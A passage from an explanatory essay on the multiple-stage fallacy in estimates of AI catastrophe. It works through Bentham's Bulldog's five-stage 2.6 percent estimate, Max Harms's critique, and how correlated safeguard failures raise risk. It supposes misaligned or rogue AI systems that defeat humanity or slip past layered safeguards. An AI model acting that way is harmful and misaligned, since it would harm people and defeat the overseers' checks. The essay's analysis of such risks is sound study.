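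A more recent staged estimate comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this, each with a probability on the assumption that the others had not worked:

1. Nobody ever builds such systems (10 percent).
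2. Ordinary training makes them safe (70 percent).
3. Better methods make them safe (70 percent).
4. People shut them down after a near miss (60 percent).
5. The systems are unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6 percent. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had conditioned on the earlier failures. He also distinguished his case from Silver's. If Trump passed the first few stages he would very likely pass the rest, whereas AI systems that turned out misaligned might still fail to kill everyone.

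Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, replied that forecasters can still make the error even if they call their figures conditional. He pointed to a remark that the doom argument looks uncertain if one takes "the outside view on each step", meaning a general sense of how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. Harms argued that a forecaster who has divided the future into specific stages must reason about the specific world at each stage, not rely on a general impression.

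The two 70 percent estimates, one for ordinary training and one for better methods, illustrate the problem. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each approach fails 55 percent of the time if it is hard and 5 percent if it is easy. Each approach then fails 30 percent of the time overall, but once ordinary training has failed, better methods have a 51 percent chance of failing. Using 51 percent instead of 30 raises the total from 2.6 to 4.4 percent. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that better methods are stronger, and that he would have given them more than 70 percent before learning that ordinary training had failed. Much like the claim that Trump's later hurdles were harder, that position is coherent but needs an argument.

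Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI system to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system might do enormous harm in a world where most are safe, or humans might gradually lose influence to machines that outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse and given it 8 percent, about three times his 2.6 percent for misaligned AI. The missing routes mattered little in Silver's estimate, but here the largest part of the risk lies outside the five stages. Quoting the 2.6 percent as the chance of an AI catastrophe therefore understates his estimate by a factor of about four.

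### Too many routes, or too many years

Adding the missing routes back can produce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a forecaster lists five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. But several of the routes probably become dangerous under the same conditions, such as very rapid progress or weak regulation. Let those conditions have a 20 percent chance, and let each route have a 46 percent chance if they hold and 1 percent if they do not. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall. The chance of at least one catastrophe is now

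0.2 × (1 − 0.54⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁵) = 0.23

or 23 percent. If the five routes were really five descriptions of the same event, it would be 10 percent. The forecaster who treats them as independent counts much of the same risk several times.

The staged method can also inflate the estimated risk of catastrophe when it multiplies chances of survival over many years. Harms illustrated this by imagining someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027 if it survived 2026, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might consider a 99 percent chance of survival reasonable for that year. Using the same figure for every year gives a survival chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and so a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

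The flaw is the same as in the six coin flips. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world is dangerous, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and a 90 percent chance that there is no risk at all. The risk in the first year is 1 percent, as in Harms's example. But after decades of survival the world is almost certainly safe, so the risk in 2093 is close to zero. The chance of catastrophe over the century is 10 percent instead of 63 percent.

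Positive dependence between steps therefore raises an estimate of catastrophe when catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together, but lowers it when survival requires several things to go right together, as in Soares's 22.5 percent illustration. A critic who corrects only the other side's list for dependence will always move the estimate toward his own view.

### Safeguards that fail together

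Clinton's leads in several states looked like separate barriers to a Trump victory, but a shared polling error overstated them all.

Developers can make the same mistake about safeguards. Suppose a dangerous AI system has to get past four, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases one flaw disables all four, perhaps because the designers relied on the same mistaken assumption each time. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10 percent, each must fail 5.3 percent of the time when the flaw is absent. The chance that all four fail is then

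0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ = 0.05

or one in 20, which is 500 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw, and a fifth or a tenth safeguard with the same flaw would not reduce it.

Testing has the same limit as Wang's polling averages. If all the tests share a blind spot, running more of them will make the measured failure rate look more precise without revealing the flaw. Close agreement between the tests is no reassurance, because they could all be missing the same flaw.

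Allowing for a shared flaw does not help much if the allowance is too small, as Wang's was. A developer could accept that safeguards may fail together, put the chance of a shared flaw at one in 5,000, and be nearly as confident as someone who had assumed independence. The estimate depends mainly on how likely the shared flaw is, which cannot be inferred just from knowing that the safeguards are correlated.

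### Few checks and one famous failure

Even seven presidential elections were too few to estimate the typical shared error precisely. For AI catastrophe, there are no past cases from which to estimate how strongly alignment difficulty links one premise to the next. The rise from 5 to 11 percent in the hard-world example came from figures chosen to make the arithmetic clear, and no data could show that they are closer to the truth than the figures with a weaker link, which gave 5.7 percent.

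AI forecasters also have no equivalent of a poll, a direct but imperfect measurement of what they want to predict. They cannot easily check Carlsmith's later stages against a market price, as Yudkowsky did with Silver's, because Carlsmith did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. Two people who disagree about alignment difficulty may have different claims in mind, and both could later believe that events had proved them right.

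Silver's failure is weak evidence against staged estimates in general. Suppose such estimates are equally likely to be accurate on average or five times too low. If an event picked at random from those given a 2 percent chance then happens, the odds that the estimates are too low become five to one, because the event would have had a 10 percent chance in that case. But critics picked Trump's nomination because he won, and few people remember staged estimates of 2 percent for things that never happened. Suppose there were fifty such estimates, all for independent events. At least one of the events would happen 64 percent of the time if the estimates were accurate and more than 99 percent of the time if they were too low. Finding one famous failure among the fifty therefore raises the odds that the estimates are too low to only about 1.6 to one.

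The size of Silver's error also cannot be used to adjust Carlsmith's estimate, because it comes from one forecaster's six guesses about one candidate. Silver later put the error at a factor of between six and ten, which would raise Carlsmith's 5 percent to between 31 and 51 percent. Carlsmith stated his conditions and gave his reasons for each figure, and a critic has to show which figure is too low.

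Some of that checking can begin before the outcome is known, as it could with Silver's later figures. Carlsmith's premises about timelines and incentives could come true years before anyone knows whether the others are true. A forecaster who had accepted his figures would then have to estimate at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a higher one if the way those premises came true also made alignment look harder than expected.
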